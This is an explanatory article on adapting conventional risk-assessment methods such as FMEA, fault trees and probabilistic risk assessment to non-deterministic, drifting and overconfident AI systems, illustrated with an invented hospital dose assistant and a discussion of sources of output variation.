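# Risk assessment for AI systems that are non-deterministic, drifting and overconfident

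## What a conventional risk assessment assumes

A risk assessment is an organised estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm, how bad that harm would be, and whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Engineers developed the main methods for machinery. Boeing and Bell Labs created one of them, the fault tree, around 1960 to study launch systems for nuclear weapons, and the nuclear power industry adopted it in the 1970s, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA introduction to the field (Boyer, 2017). Chemical plants, transport and medicine have used such methods since.

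AI systems fit the assumptions of conventional risk assessment less well. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word from a probability distribution, can answer the same question differently on two occasions and can word a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Before such models were in wide use, Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, observed in *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* (2018) that likelihood and consequence had guided safety effort for more than forty years, and that both become hard to reason about when a control system must rely only on its past training in a novel situation. Chambers, a scientist at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tried the older methods on a self-driving factory vehicle in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence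 (AI) based Systems* (2025). Chambers concluded that engineers can adapt these methods, at least for simple AI systems, but that some of their usual assumptions appear not to hold.

### Terms and the assessment cycle

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In ordinary engineering usage, a failure is an event in which a part or system does not do what its users require.

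An invented bedside warmer, which heats intravenous fluid before it enters a patient's vein, illustrates the difference between a hazard, a failure and a harm. A thermostat switches the heating element on and off. If the fluid gets too hot, a separate cut-out breaks the circuit, and if the cut-out does not work, an alarm alerts a nurse, who clamps the line. Hot fluid is the hazard, a thermostat stuck in the "on" position is a failure, and an injury to the patient is the harm. Most failures of the warmer hurt nobody. Hot fluid can also injure a patient when no part has failed, for instance when someone sets the temperature too high.

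ISO/IEC arranges the work as a loop. The assessment team first describes who will use the product and how, including misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. It then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. The probability part of that estimate depends on how many patients use the warmer, how often it overheats, and the chance that someone can avoid or limit the injury. The team then evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with a risk acceptability criterion, a rule fixed beforehand about which risk people may accept, sometimes a number such as a maximum yearly frequency. If the risk is too high, the team adds safeguards (measures that make a failure less likely, less harmful or easier to catch) and repeats the process, partly because a safeguard can introduce a new hazard. The risk that remains at the end is the residual risk. Once the warmer is in service,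 the hospital monitors whether failures occur at the rate the team predicted.

### Three methods on one machine

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts. The team lists the ways in which each part can fail and scores every entry, commonly from 1 to 10, for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for detection. The detection score runs against intuition, since a high number means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The product of the scores is the risk priority number, and the team uses it to decide what to deal with first. With invented scores, part of the warmer's worksheet might look like this:

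| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat sticks on | Fluid overheats unless the cut-out acts | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Cut-out seizes | None, until the thermostat sticks | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Heating element burns out | Cold fluid reaches the patient | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

The seized cut-out ranks highest, although it is the rarest of these failures, because nothing reveals it while the thermostat works. Reliability engineers call this a hidden failure. The everyday example in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* is a flat spare tyre. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocacy and research group. A monthly test of the cut-out might lower its detection score from 8 to 3, and the product from 216 to 81.

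The scores are ranks, so a product of 216 does not mean twice the risk of 108. Multiplying them can also place a severe failure below a milder one. In Chambers's worksheet for the factory vehicle, the top entry is a vision system that misreads its surroundings and may miss a person (9 × 5 × 7 = 315). An attack on the sensors that could hide a real obstacle has the highest severity, 10, but its product is only 160. An assessor who went by product alone would treat a navigation fault (severity 7, product 168) before the attack, although the fault's listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

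In an FMEA, engineers consider failures one at a time, but hot fluid reaches the patient only if several things go wrong together. To analyse combinations, engineers draw a fault tree. They write the unwanted event at the top and work down through its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. For hot fluid from the warmer to reach the patient, the thermostat must stick AND the cut-out must fail to open AND nobody must clamp the line in time. Nobody clamps the line in time if the alarm doesn't sound OR the nurse comes too late.

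Suppose that a thermostat sticks once in ten years (0.1 per year), that the cut-out fails on 1 occasion in 100 when the warmer needs it, that the alarm stays silent on 2 in 100, and that the nurse comes too late on 8 in 100. Under an OR, small probabilities roughly add, so nobody clamps the line on about 10 occasions in 100. Under an AND, they multiply:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0001 per year.

One warmer would therefore deliver overheated fluid about once in 10,000 years, and a hospital with 200 warmers could expect about one such event every 50 years. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that produces the top event and would not do so if any one of them were removed. The warmer has two minimal cut sets. Both include failure of the thermostat and failure of the cut-out, along with either an alarm that doesn't sound or a nurse who responds too late.

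An event tree works forward from an initiating event to all its possible outcomes, including the harmless ones, whereas a fault tree works back from one bad outcome to its causes. In this example, the thermostat sticks 0.1 times a year. In 99 cases out of 100, the cut-out opens and the sequence ends. In the remaining case, the nurse either clamps the line, which interrupts the treatment (0.0009 per year), or does not (0.0001 per year).

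Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines such trees into a model of a whole installation. Apostolakis's handbook chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, lists the questions it answers: what can go wrong, what the consequences are, and how likely they are. Analysts define the end states they want to avoid, list the disturbances that could lead to them, draw an event tree for each disturbance, and use fault trees to calculate the branch probabilities. In Boyer's teaching example, the disturbance is a fuel leak on a spacecraft, and the branches are whether the crew's systems detect the leak, whether they isolate it, and whether it damages the flight electronics or the scientific instruments. A controller failure appears in the fault trees for both detection and isolation, so multiplying the two failure probabilities would underestimate the chance that both fail.

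The warmer has the same weakness if its thermostat and cut-out come from one supplier. If the defect that jams the thermostat also jams the cut-out in 5 percent of cases, the cut-out fails about 6 times in 100 instead of once, and the yearly frequency of overheated fluid rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and Boyer says every large assessment of a machine with backup parts must include it. A PRA also carries the uncertainty in its inputs through to the result. For example, Boyer gives an illustrative mean risk of 1 in 90, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 127 to 1 in 63.

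### Random and systematic failure

The thermostat's figure of once in ten years would come from counting failures. Hardware fails from physical causes such as wear and tear, which the ILO Encyclopaedia describes as occurring randomly in time. Nobody can predict when a particular thermostat will stick, but a few thousand in service yield a usable failure rate.

Software does not wear out. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) called it "pure design", meaning that its failures always result from design mistakes. Engineers class such failures as systematic. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a systematic failure as one that occurs consistently under particular conditions and can be reproduced by deliberately applying those conditions (*systematic failure*, 2015). If a program in the warmer misreads any temperature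 that a nurse types with a decimal comma, it will misread every such entry until a programmer corrects the program.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that a program of this kind has a failure rate, even though it either contains the fault or does not, because engineers are uncertain about its inputs. They do not know which inputs trigger a failure (if they did, they would repair the fault) or which inputs will arrive next. If 1 entry in 2,000 contains a decimal comma, this deterministic program fails about once in 2,000 uses. The rate depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is the mix of requests and conditions that occur in real use, with their frequencies. If the warmer were moved to a ward where everyone types commas, the program would fail every time. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warned that running without failure in one setting is usually not a reason to expect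 the same in another, even a similar one.

Engineers still disagree about how far to trust such rates. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, contains a method that treats each run of a program as a trial with a fixed chance of success. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a chapter on that method, reports that this approach has succeeded in assessing protection software at British nuclear power plants. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, does not let assessors use failure rates for software as they would for hardware. Daniels and Tudor (2022) agree with the aviation standard in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and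 then fail on the next leap day.

Failure rates were disputed for conventional software even before AI. Both camps accept that a program that fails in some circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. They disagree about whether testers can ever know that their trials represent future circumstances. The leap-day program shows how easily a tester can leave out a condition that matters without suspecting it. It does not refute the use of probability, because four years without a leap day are a poor sample of the calendar.

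### Four assumptions that AI strains

An engineer usually starts investigating a reported fault by trying to reproduce it. That works for the decimal comma because a systematic fault repeats under the same conditions. In a second invented example, a hospital assistant that runs on a language model answers staff questions about drug doses. A nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient of a given weight and gets a figure ten times too high. The pharmacist types in the same question and gets the right one. The assistant is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. The pharmacist's correct answer therefore does not rule out a fault, and passing a single test beforehand would have proved little.

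Johnson (2016), in *Techniques for Supporting the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, used "non-determinism" more broadly, to include software whose behaviour changes as it learns. Change over time needs different remedies from variation between runs, so the word here covers only variation between runs. Even in that narrow sense, not every AI system is non-deterministic. Adelard, a safety consultancy, claims in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, that AI components consistently give the same output for the same input, as any software does. That is true of an image classifier that always returns its highest-scoring label, but not of a language model that draws each piece of a word at random from a distribution. Adelard's broader advice still applies despite this exception. AI failures may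 be systematic in principle, but nobody can work out which inputs will cause them, so assessors do better to treat them as chance events.

Using a yearly frequency, as for the thermostat, also assumes that the failure rate holds steady between inspections or changes in a way that engineers can foresee. Thermostats age slowly and in similar ways, so a maintenance department can set an inspection interval. Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's performance, caused by changes in the system, its inputs or its users. The dose assistant may drift when its supplier replaces the model, when the hospital adopts new drugs, or when staff who once asked only about adults begin to ask about newborns. Adelard warns that retraining a model to fix one error changes its behaviour across all inputs, even those that seem unrelated to the error, in ways that nobody can feasibly predict. The 61508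 Association's *AI and Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from an industry group, states that when a system keeps learning in service, the assessor's assumptions are valid only for a limited time.

Chambers similarly concluded that drift continuously changes the risk, yet one of his worksheets gives collisions from drift a fixed starting frequency of once in ten years. The method requires a number there, but the worksheet doesn't indicate how long that number would stay accurate.

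Monitoring depends in turn on people noticing harm soon enough to count it. If the warmer overheats, the injury shows quickly and the nurse knows which machine to report. If the assistant recommends slightly too much of a drug that damages the kidneys over months, the patient sees different doctors in the meantime, and few of them would connect the damage to a question somebody typed months earlier. This is delayed harm, which occurs or comes to light long after the output that caused it. The definitions cover it, since ISO/IEC explicitly allows for long-term health consequences, but incident counts can miss it. A quarter without incident reports may mean that the assistant is safe or that its errors have not surfaced yet. Hidden failures in ordinary machinery are easier to handle. A technician can find a seized cut-out in a minute by testing it, but no equivalent test gives early warning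 of an injury that takes months to develop.

The multiplication in the warmer's fault tree also assumes that safeguards fail independently of the system they guard and of one another. Chambers examined this assumption with a layer of protection analysis, a simplified calculation that multiplies the frequency of a disturbance by the probability that each safeguard fails. A navigation error from drift threatens a collision 0.1 times a year. The safeguards, with their failure probabilities, are an anomaly detector inside the vehicle (0.1), a remote operator (0.1), a separate laser-based collision avoidance system (0.01) and an emergency stop button (0.1). The product is one collision in a million years, well within the target of one in 100,000 years.

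Chambers noted that the anomaly detector may fail along with the vehicle's main AI if both learned from similar data. Without the detector, the result only just meets the target. The worksheet does not analyze a second dependence, which is that the remote override and the stop button both depend on a person noticing that something is wrong. If nobody notices and the detector also fails, the laser system is the only protection left, and the frequency rises to one in 1,000 years, a hundred times the target. This is a worst case, but it uses the same numbers and only removes the assumption that the protections fail independently.

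People who check a language model's output have less to go on than the nurse beside the warmer. Her alarm sounds when the fluid is hot, whatever the thermostat reads, but the dose assistant gives no comparable signal when it is wrong. An AI system is overconfident when it states or implies a higher chance of being right than its record supports, and a fluent answer with a specific dose implies a high chance. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The causes Adelard lists include users' doubts about their own ability at a complex task, and trust that they formed on simple cases or while the system still performed well. Someone who asks the assistant because she does not know the dose will struggle to spot an error in the answer.

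Suppose 1 in 100 of the assistant's answers is wrong. A hospital that relies on nurses to catch nine in ten of these errors will expect 1 answer in 1,000 to lead to a wrong dose. If most of the errors are hard to spot and persuasively worded, and nurses catch only half of them, the figure is 1 in 200. The hospital could not have predicted this from how often nurses catch obvious errors.

### Which tools carry over

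Safety engineers have dealt with versions of all these difficulties for decades. They plan maintenance around wear. The assessments that Boyer describes cover common-cause failures and human errors that precede an accident, start one or occur in response to it. Analysts revise a "living" model in these assessments as new data come in. ISO/IEC ranks design changes above guards and instructions because well-designed guards sometimes fail and users do not always follow instructions. Engineers have also overestimated independence before. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs were each extremely reliable but failed on the same tests substantially more often than the researchers expected.

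The former ExxonMobil engineer in MIRI's series points out that safety and reliability engineers usually have years if not decades of failure data and detailed causal models, while the companies that build the most advanced AI have benchmarks. A hospital can look up how often thermostats stick, but not how often this month's version of a dose assistant misstates a dose on its own wards, and last year's figure may describe a different model.

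The methods therefore carry over to AI systems better than the numbers do. A fault tree's AND and OR logic applies to a dose assistant as well as to a warmer, and so does the FMEA practice of going through failures one by one. Chambers extended the related hazard and operability study, in which a team works through a design with prompt words such as "more" or "less", by adding prompts that include "drift" and "overconfidence". The added prompts take little effort to use and can help a team find hazards it would otherwise miss. An occurrence score, however, needs fresh measurement on the current system, and a detection score needs evidence about what real users notice. Assessors should also check whether two safeguards fail together before multiplying their failure probabilities.

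*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies that aim to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most cognitive tasks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks PRA for general-purpose models. It is still uncertain how well any of these adaptations predict harm. Chambers's worksheets are conceptual. He did not check their scores against accident records, and the presentation is not HSE policy. He also cautioned that reassessment at fixed intervals, or after a triggering event, can miss risks that change between assessments. Boyer had already noted that PRA traces combinations of component failures well but is typically poor at finding risks from interactions nobody designed.

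## Defining the system, its use and its failures

The hospital needs a count of the dose assistant's failures to give it an occurrence score, and it cannot count them until it has settled what the system is, how staff use it and which answers are wrong. A thermostat comes with a part number and a specification, but for an AI system the assessment team usually has to write the equivalent itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, so if a prompt, a tool or the model changes, the team needs to retest whatever the change affects.

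### The worked example

The dose assistant is the worked example from here on. The hospital, the assistant and all figures about them are invented. Before testing, the team writes down the following:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, standing instructions, the hospital's drug formulary (which the assistant searches), a dose calculator, randomness setting, filters |
| Intended use | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists ask for the dose of a named drug for a described patient. The assistant cannot order or give drugs. |
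| Foreseeable misuse | Staff leave out the patient's weight or kidney function, ask about drugs outside the formulary, or skip the usual second check on a busy night |
| Operational profile | 200,000 questions a year: 90% about adults, 9% about children, 1% about newborns |
| Unit of exposure | One question and its answer, in a fresh session |
| Severity class "dangerously wrong" | The dose, too high or too low, could cause harm that needs treatment, or worse |
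| Severity class "tenfold overdose" | The dose is at least ten times the correct one. These answers also count as dangerously wrong. |
| Judge of failure | Two pharmacists check the answer separately against the formulary, and a third settles disagreements |

The model's name alone does not identify the system. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) also counts caching (the reuse of stored results) and routing (the choice of which model handles a request) as parts of the configuration. A hospital that buys the assistant from a supplier may not be able to see these parts, and an unannounced update can change them.

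The operational profile matters because one model can handle some requests well and others badly. Zhao reports that *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions. The model scored 90.9% on one set and 55.2% on the other. Weighting these scores by the mix of requests gives a failure rate of about 13% for people who send nine easier requests for every harder one, and about 41% for people with the opposite mix. The hospital can estimate its own mix from a log of past questions, but the log will contain few questions about rare groups such as newborns, who account for only about five questions a day.

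Changing the unit of exposure can change the rate severalfold. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and staff ask four questions per conversation, as many as 1 conversation in 250 contains a dangerous answer. Pan and colleagues suggest units such as task-hours or calls to software tools for systems that act on their own. The hospital counts single answers and has the assistant clear its memory after each one, so that earlier exchanges cannot affect later answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their statistical method to fresh sessions for the same reason. If the hospital later allows follow-up questions, it will need new evidence.

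Severity classes separate trivial mistakes from lethal ones, which a single error rate combines. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this point about AI advice to orthodontists in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. A single rate gives equal weight to an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol, although they would lead a clinician to do very different things.

The team must also decide how to count refusals. Pan and colleagues count a refusal as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. Zhao argues that whether a refusal is a success depends on what service the users require. The hospital records refusals separately from its two severity classes, because an assistant that refused every question would otherwise have a perfect record.

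### From single requests to a failure probability

For a deterministic program, Zhao writes the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as a sum over all possible requests. In simplified notation:

PFD = Σ p(x) × F(x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of request x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on that request and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total frequency of requests that trigger a failure, which is 1 in 2,000 for the decimal-comma fault.

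For a non-deterministic system, the 0-or-1 indicator gives way to q(x), the chance that request x fails on a given run:

PFD = Σ p(x) × q(x)

If every q(x) is 0 or 1, this is the same formula as before. For the hospital, the team can group the requests and use the average q in each group. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic for dangerously wrong answers:

| Patients | Share of questions | Average q | Contribution to PFD | Expected per year |
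|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 90 |
| Children | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00045 | 90 |
| Newborns | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 20 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00100 | 200 |

Children account for 9% of the questions but 45% of the dangerous answers. If the hospital opened a larger neonatal unit, and newborns rose to 10% of questions while the adult share fell by the same amount, the PFD would rise to about 0.0019, or 371 dangerous answers a year, without any change to the model.

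Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. The hospital's staff ask about 548 questions a day. If the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.001 and failures are independent, the chance of a day without a dangerously wrong answer is 0.999^548, or about 58%.

The same PFD can describe very different systems. Suppose that assistant A always gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000 and never errs on the rest, while assistant B errs on every question once in 1,000 runs on average. Both have a PFD of 0.001. Asking twice and comparing the answers would expose almost all of B's errors and none of A's. Repetition also matters in testing. If q(x) is 0.05 for some question, a single test of it passes 95% of the time, and ten tests all pass about 60% of the time.

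Outputs also vary with the wording of a request. A nurse can ask for the paracetamol dose of a 12 kg child in dozens of ways, and a profile that lists these as one request hides the differences between them. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that preserved the meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. Repeated tests of a single wording measure only the model's randomness, so the q for such a request must also average over the wordings staff use, in proportion to how often they use them.

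### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate reliability

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can repair their causes, and deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving examination.

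The number of faults found is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao illustrates this with a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team could therefore spend months repairing faults in the dose assistant without making the wards noticeably safer.

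Benchmarks, the public test sets developers use to compare models, have the same limitation. Many contain difficult questions chosen to expose weaknesses, in proportions unrelated to any hospital's work. If the pharmacists write 300 trick questions and the assistant fails 30, the 10% failure rate applies only to those questions. The rate on the wards could be far lower, or it could be higher if the pharmacists overlooked a common type of question.

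A team can still use difficult cases in an estimate if it knows how it chose them. If half the test questions concern newborns, who account for 1% of real use, each newborn result should have a weight of 0.02 and every other result a weight of 1.98. Reweighting has limits, as Zhao notes, because it cannot provide results for requests that the test left out.

An acceptance test also needs a decision rule. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a company will accept a customer-support service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. That bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at that confidence level. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and a bound of 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%. Zhao presents the full approach as a research agenda and has not validated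 it on a deployed service. The distinction between the two kinds of testing is much older and does not depend on that agenda.

### Who judges that an answer was wrong

Both formulas assume that someone can tell a failure from a success. Pharmacists can, but their time is expensive, and developers increasingly use a second language model as the judge. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested such judges. She took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated patient-record system, inserted one error into each of 416 copies, and had six models judge the originals and the copies.

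When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record, they flagged the faulty copies 75 percentage points more often than the originals. MedGemma, the one model with medical training, still passed four of the nine most serious overdoses, all tenfold, while the other judges passed none. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge called the record safe even though its explanation acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

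In Ghafouri's study, a simple rule-based checker caught every tenfold dose error but none of the wrong drug, test or referral codes. Together with a majority vote of the judges, it caught 97% of all errors. These were single, deliberately inserted errors, and Ghafouri assigned their severity by rule, without review by clinicians, so the figures may not apply to the mistakes an assistant makes by itself.

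When failures are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's warnings. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Only 0.1% of the dose assistant's answers are dangerously wrong. If an automated judge flagged 90% of those and 3% of all other answers, over a year it would flag 180 of the 200 dangerous answers and about 5,994 others. The share of answers flagged, 3.1%, would be about thirty times the true failure rate.

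Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such scores with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for failures, it is:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the hospital, (0.03087 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) gives the correct 0.001, but the result is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-alarm rate. If the team had measured that rate as 2.5% when it was really 3%, the formula would give 0.0067, nearly seven times the true value. If it had measured 3.1%, the estimate would be negative.

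A judge's error rates can also change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap between a judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate on biology questions. For one judge, the gap was 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. The hospital therefore cannot assume that its old correction still works after an update to the assistant. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may also have the same blind spots (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 2026).

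For these reasons the hospital keeps the pharmacists as its judges and uses the automated judge only to choose which answers they read first. The pharmacists also read a random sample of the answers it passed, to find out what it misses.

### Hazards for the worksheet

The hospital can now begin its FMEA. Car makers' guidance lists seven ways in which a function can fail, and Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, examined how well these fit AI components. "Intermittent function" suits an answer that varies between runs, and "exceeding function" suits an overdose. For outputs that fall into categories, such as a recognised road sign, the researchers drop "degraded function" because, they argue, degraded information is simply an incorrect value. That makes sense for a single output, but an assessor who dropped it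 for the dose assistant could miss drift, in which wrong answers become more frequent but each looks like earlier ones.

Four rows that a worksheet for ordinary equipment would probably lack are:

| Failure | Example | Effect | Signal to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying answer | A nurse and a pharmacist ask the same question and get different doses | The pharmacist's correct answer hides the nurse's wrong one | Different doses when the team repeats a question |
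| Silent update | The supplier replaces the model overnight | Earlier test results no longer apply | Changed results on a fixed set of daily test questions |
| Confident error | The assistant gives a tenfold dose in its usual firm wording | A nurse gives the dose | Conflict with the formulary, above all where stated confidence is high |
| Slow loss of skill | Staff stop working out doses themselves | Fewer people can recognise a wrong dose or manage without the assistant | Falling scores when staff calculate doses unaided |

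The loss of skill can occur even if the assistant works perfectly, so a team that lists only component failures will miss it.

The detection score is the weakest part of such a worksheet. Suppose the team gives the confident error a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and, because a second nurse checks every dose, a detection score of 3, for a product of 60. If the second nurse checks by asking the same assistant, or has no reason to doubt a plausible figure, the detection score should be closer to 9, which raises the product to about 180.

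Even a measured detection rate can mislead, because it averages over errors that differ in how easily people notice them. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 absurd and 20 plausible, and nurses catch all the absurd ones but none of the plausible ones. Their detection rate is 80%, and 20 patients receive a wrong dose. If a new version of the model eliminates the absurd answers, wrong answers fall by 80% and the detection rate drops to zero, but the same 20 patients still receive a wrong dose. An assessor who lowered the occurrence score and left the detection score unchanged would wrongly record a large improvement.

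Zhao cites research by Zhou and colleagues that found some evidence of this pattern in several older model families. Versions that developers had adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions. A detection score for the dose assistant should therefore come from tests with plausible errors.

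Published templates help with other parts of the work. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the development of a machine-learning model into eleven steps, from requests for data to feedback from use, and lists possible failures and remedies for each, with the usual scoring columns. In the last step, for example, a lack of feedback can leave drift undetected, and the remedies include monitoring and safety indicators with set limits. The template covers how a model is produced and does not analyse individual answers. A hospital that buys a finished assistant controls little before the last three steps (deployment, validation and feedback), so it would have to ask the supplier about the earlier ones. The paper leaves a worked demonstration of the method's benefits to future work.

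ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published in June 2026, explains how to apply ISO 14971, the established risk process for medical devices, to devices that use machine learning. It explicitly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it would not cover the dose assistant even if regulators classed the assistant as a medical device. NSF, a certification organisation, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" in its review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), because language models meet the document's own definition of machine learning.

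Much of the guidance is useful to the hospital anyway. The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, recommends a team that includes specialists in machine learning, software testing, usability and clinical work. It also advises developers to set a model's acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results don't influence them. According to NSF, the published version includes a table of hazards, among them excessive trust in the device, and calls for manufacturers to plan for drift, retraining and a return to an earlier version. It lists sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift as things to decide, but does not develop methods for setting them.

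## Measuring a failure rate when answers vary

The hospital has defined a dangerous answer and chosen people to recognise one. It still has to estimate q(x), the chance that question x gets a dangerous answer on any one run. The reason the answers vary determines how many questions it should ask and how many times it should repeat each one.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model computes a score for every candidate next piece of text. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

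probability of piece i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the dose assistant is about to state a dose in milligrams and has only two plausible continuations: the correct "180", with a score of 6, and a tenfold overdose, "1800", with a score of 3. It gives the overdose on 4.7% of runs at a temperature of 1, 0.25% at 0.5, and 18% at 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the continuation with the highest score, which here is "180".

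The random draws come from a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that reusing a seed reproduces a run only if the model, its complete input and the arithmetic also stay the same. If someone edits the formulary between two runs, the assistant's search returns different text, and reusing the seed does not reproduce the first run. Some models have no working temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes Microsoft documentation that lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting, but the setting has no effect.

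Even at temperature zero, answers can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 would round back to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and a different split can slightly change the total.

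The order of the additions depends mainly on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how busy the server is. A nurse's question at 3 a.m. and a pharmacist's identical question at noon can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic. Many engineers had believed that the order depended on which part of the processor finished first, but Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that this was not the main cause. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor, it got exactly the same result each time.

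The differences are tiny, and at temperature zero they change the output only when two continuations have almost the same score. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in batches of different sizes and compared the probabilities of each token. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. But one changed token can change everything the model writes after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

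### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Batch-invariant computation adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab used it and got 1,000 identical texts, but a test that took 26 seconds with the usual software took 42 with this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method. A hospital that runs its own model can use it. A hospital that rents a model usually cannot, since hosted services currently offer no guarantee of identical outputs, according to *GYROval* (2026). Anthropic's documentation states that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

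The method removes only the influence of other people's requests. A new processor or software version can still change the rounding, an unannounced update can change the model, and a nurse who words the question differently gives the model a different input.

Lowering the temperature does not make answers more accurate either. If "1800" had the higher score in the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero would raise the frequency of the overdose from 95% to 100%. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) observed a mild version of this in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They put each question of a multiple-choice test to Llama-3.3-70B ten times and called the model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, the share of consistent questions rose from 94% to 98%, but accuracy stayed at 80.5%.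 The share of questions on which the model was consistently wrong rose from 16% to 18%.

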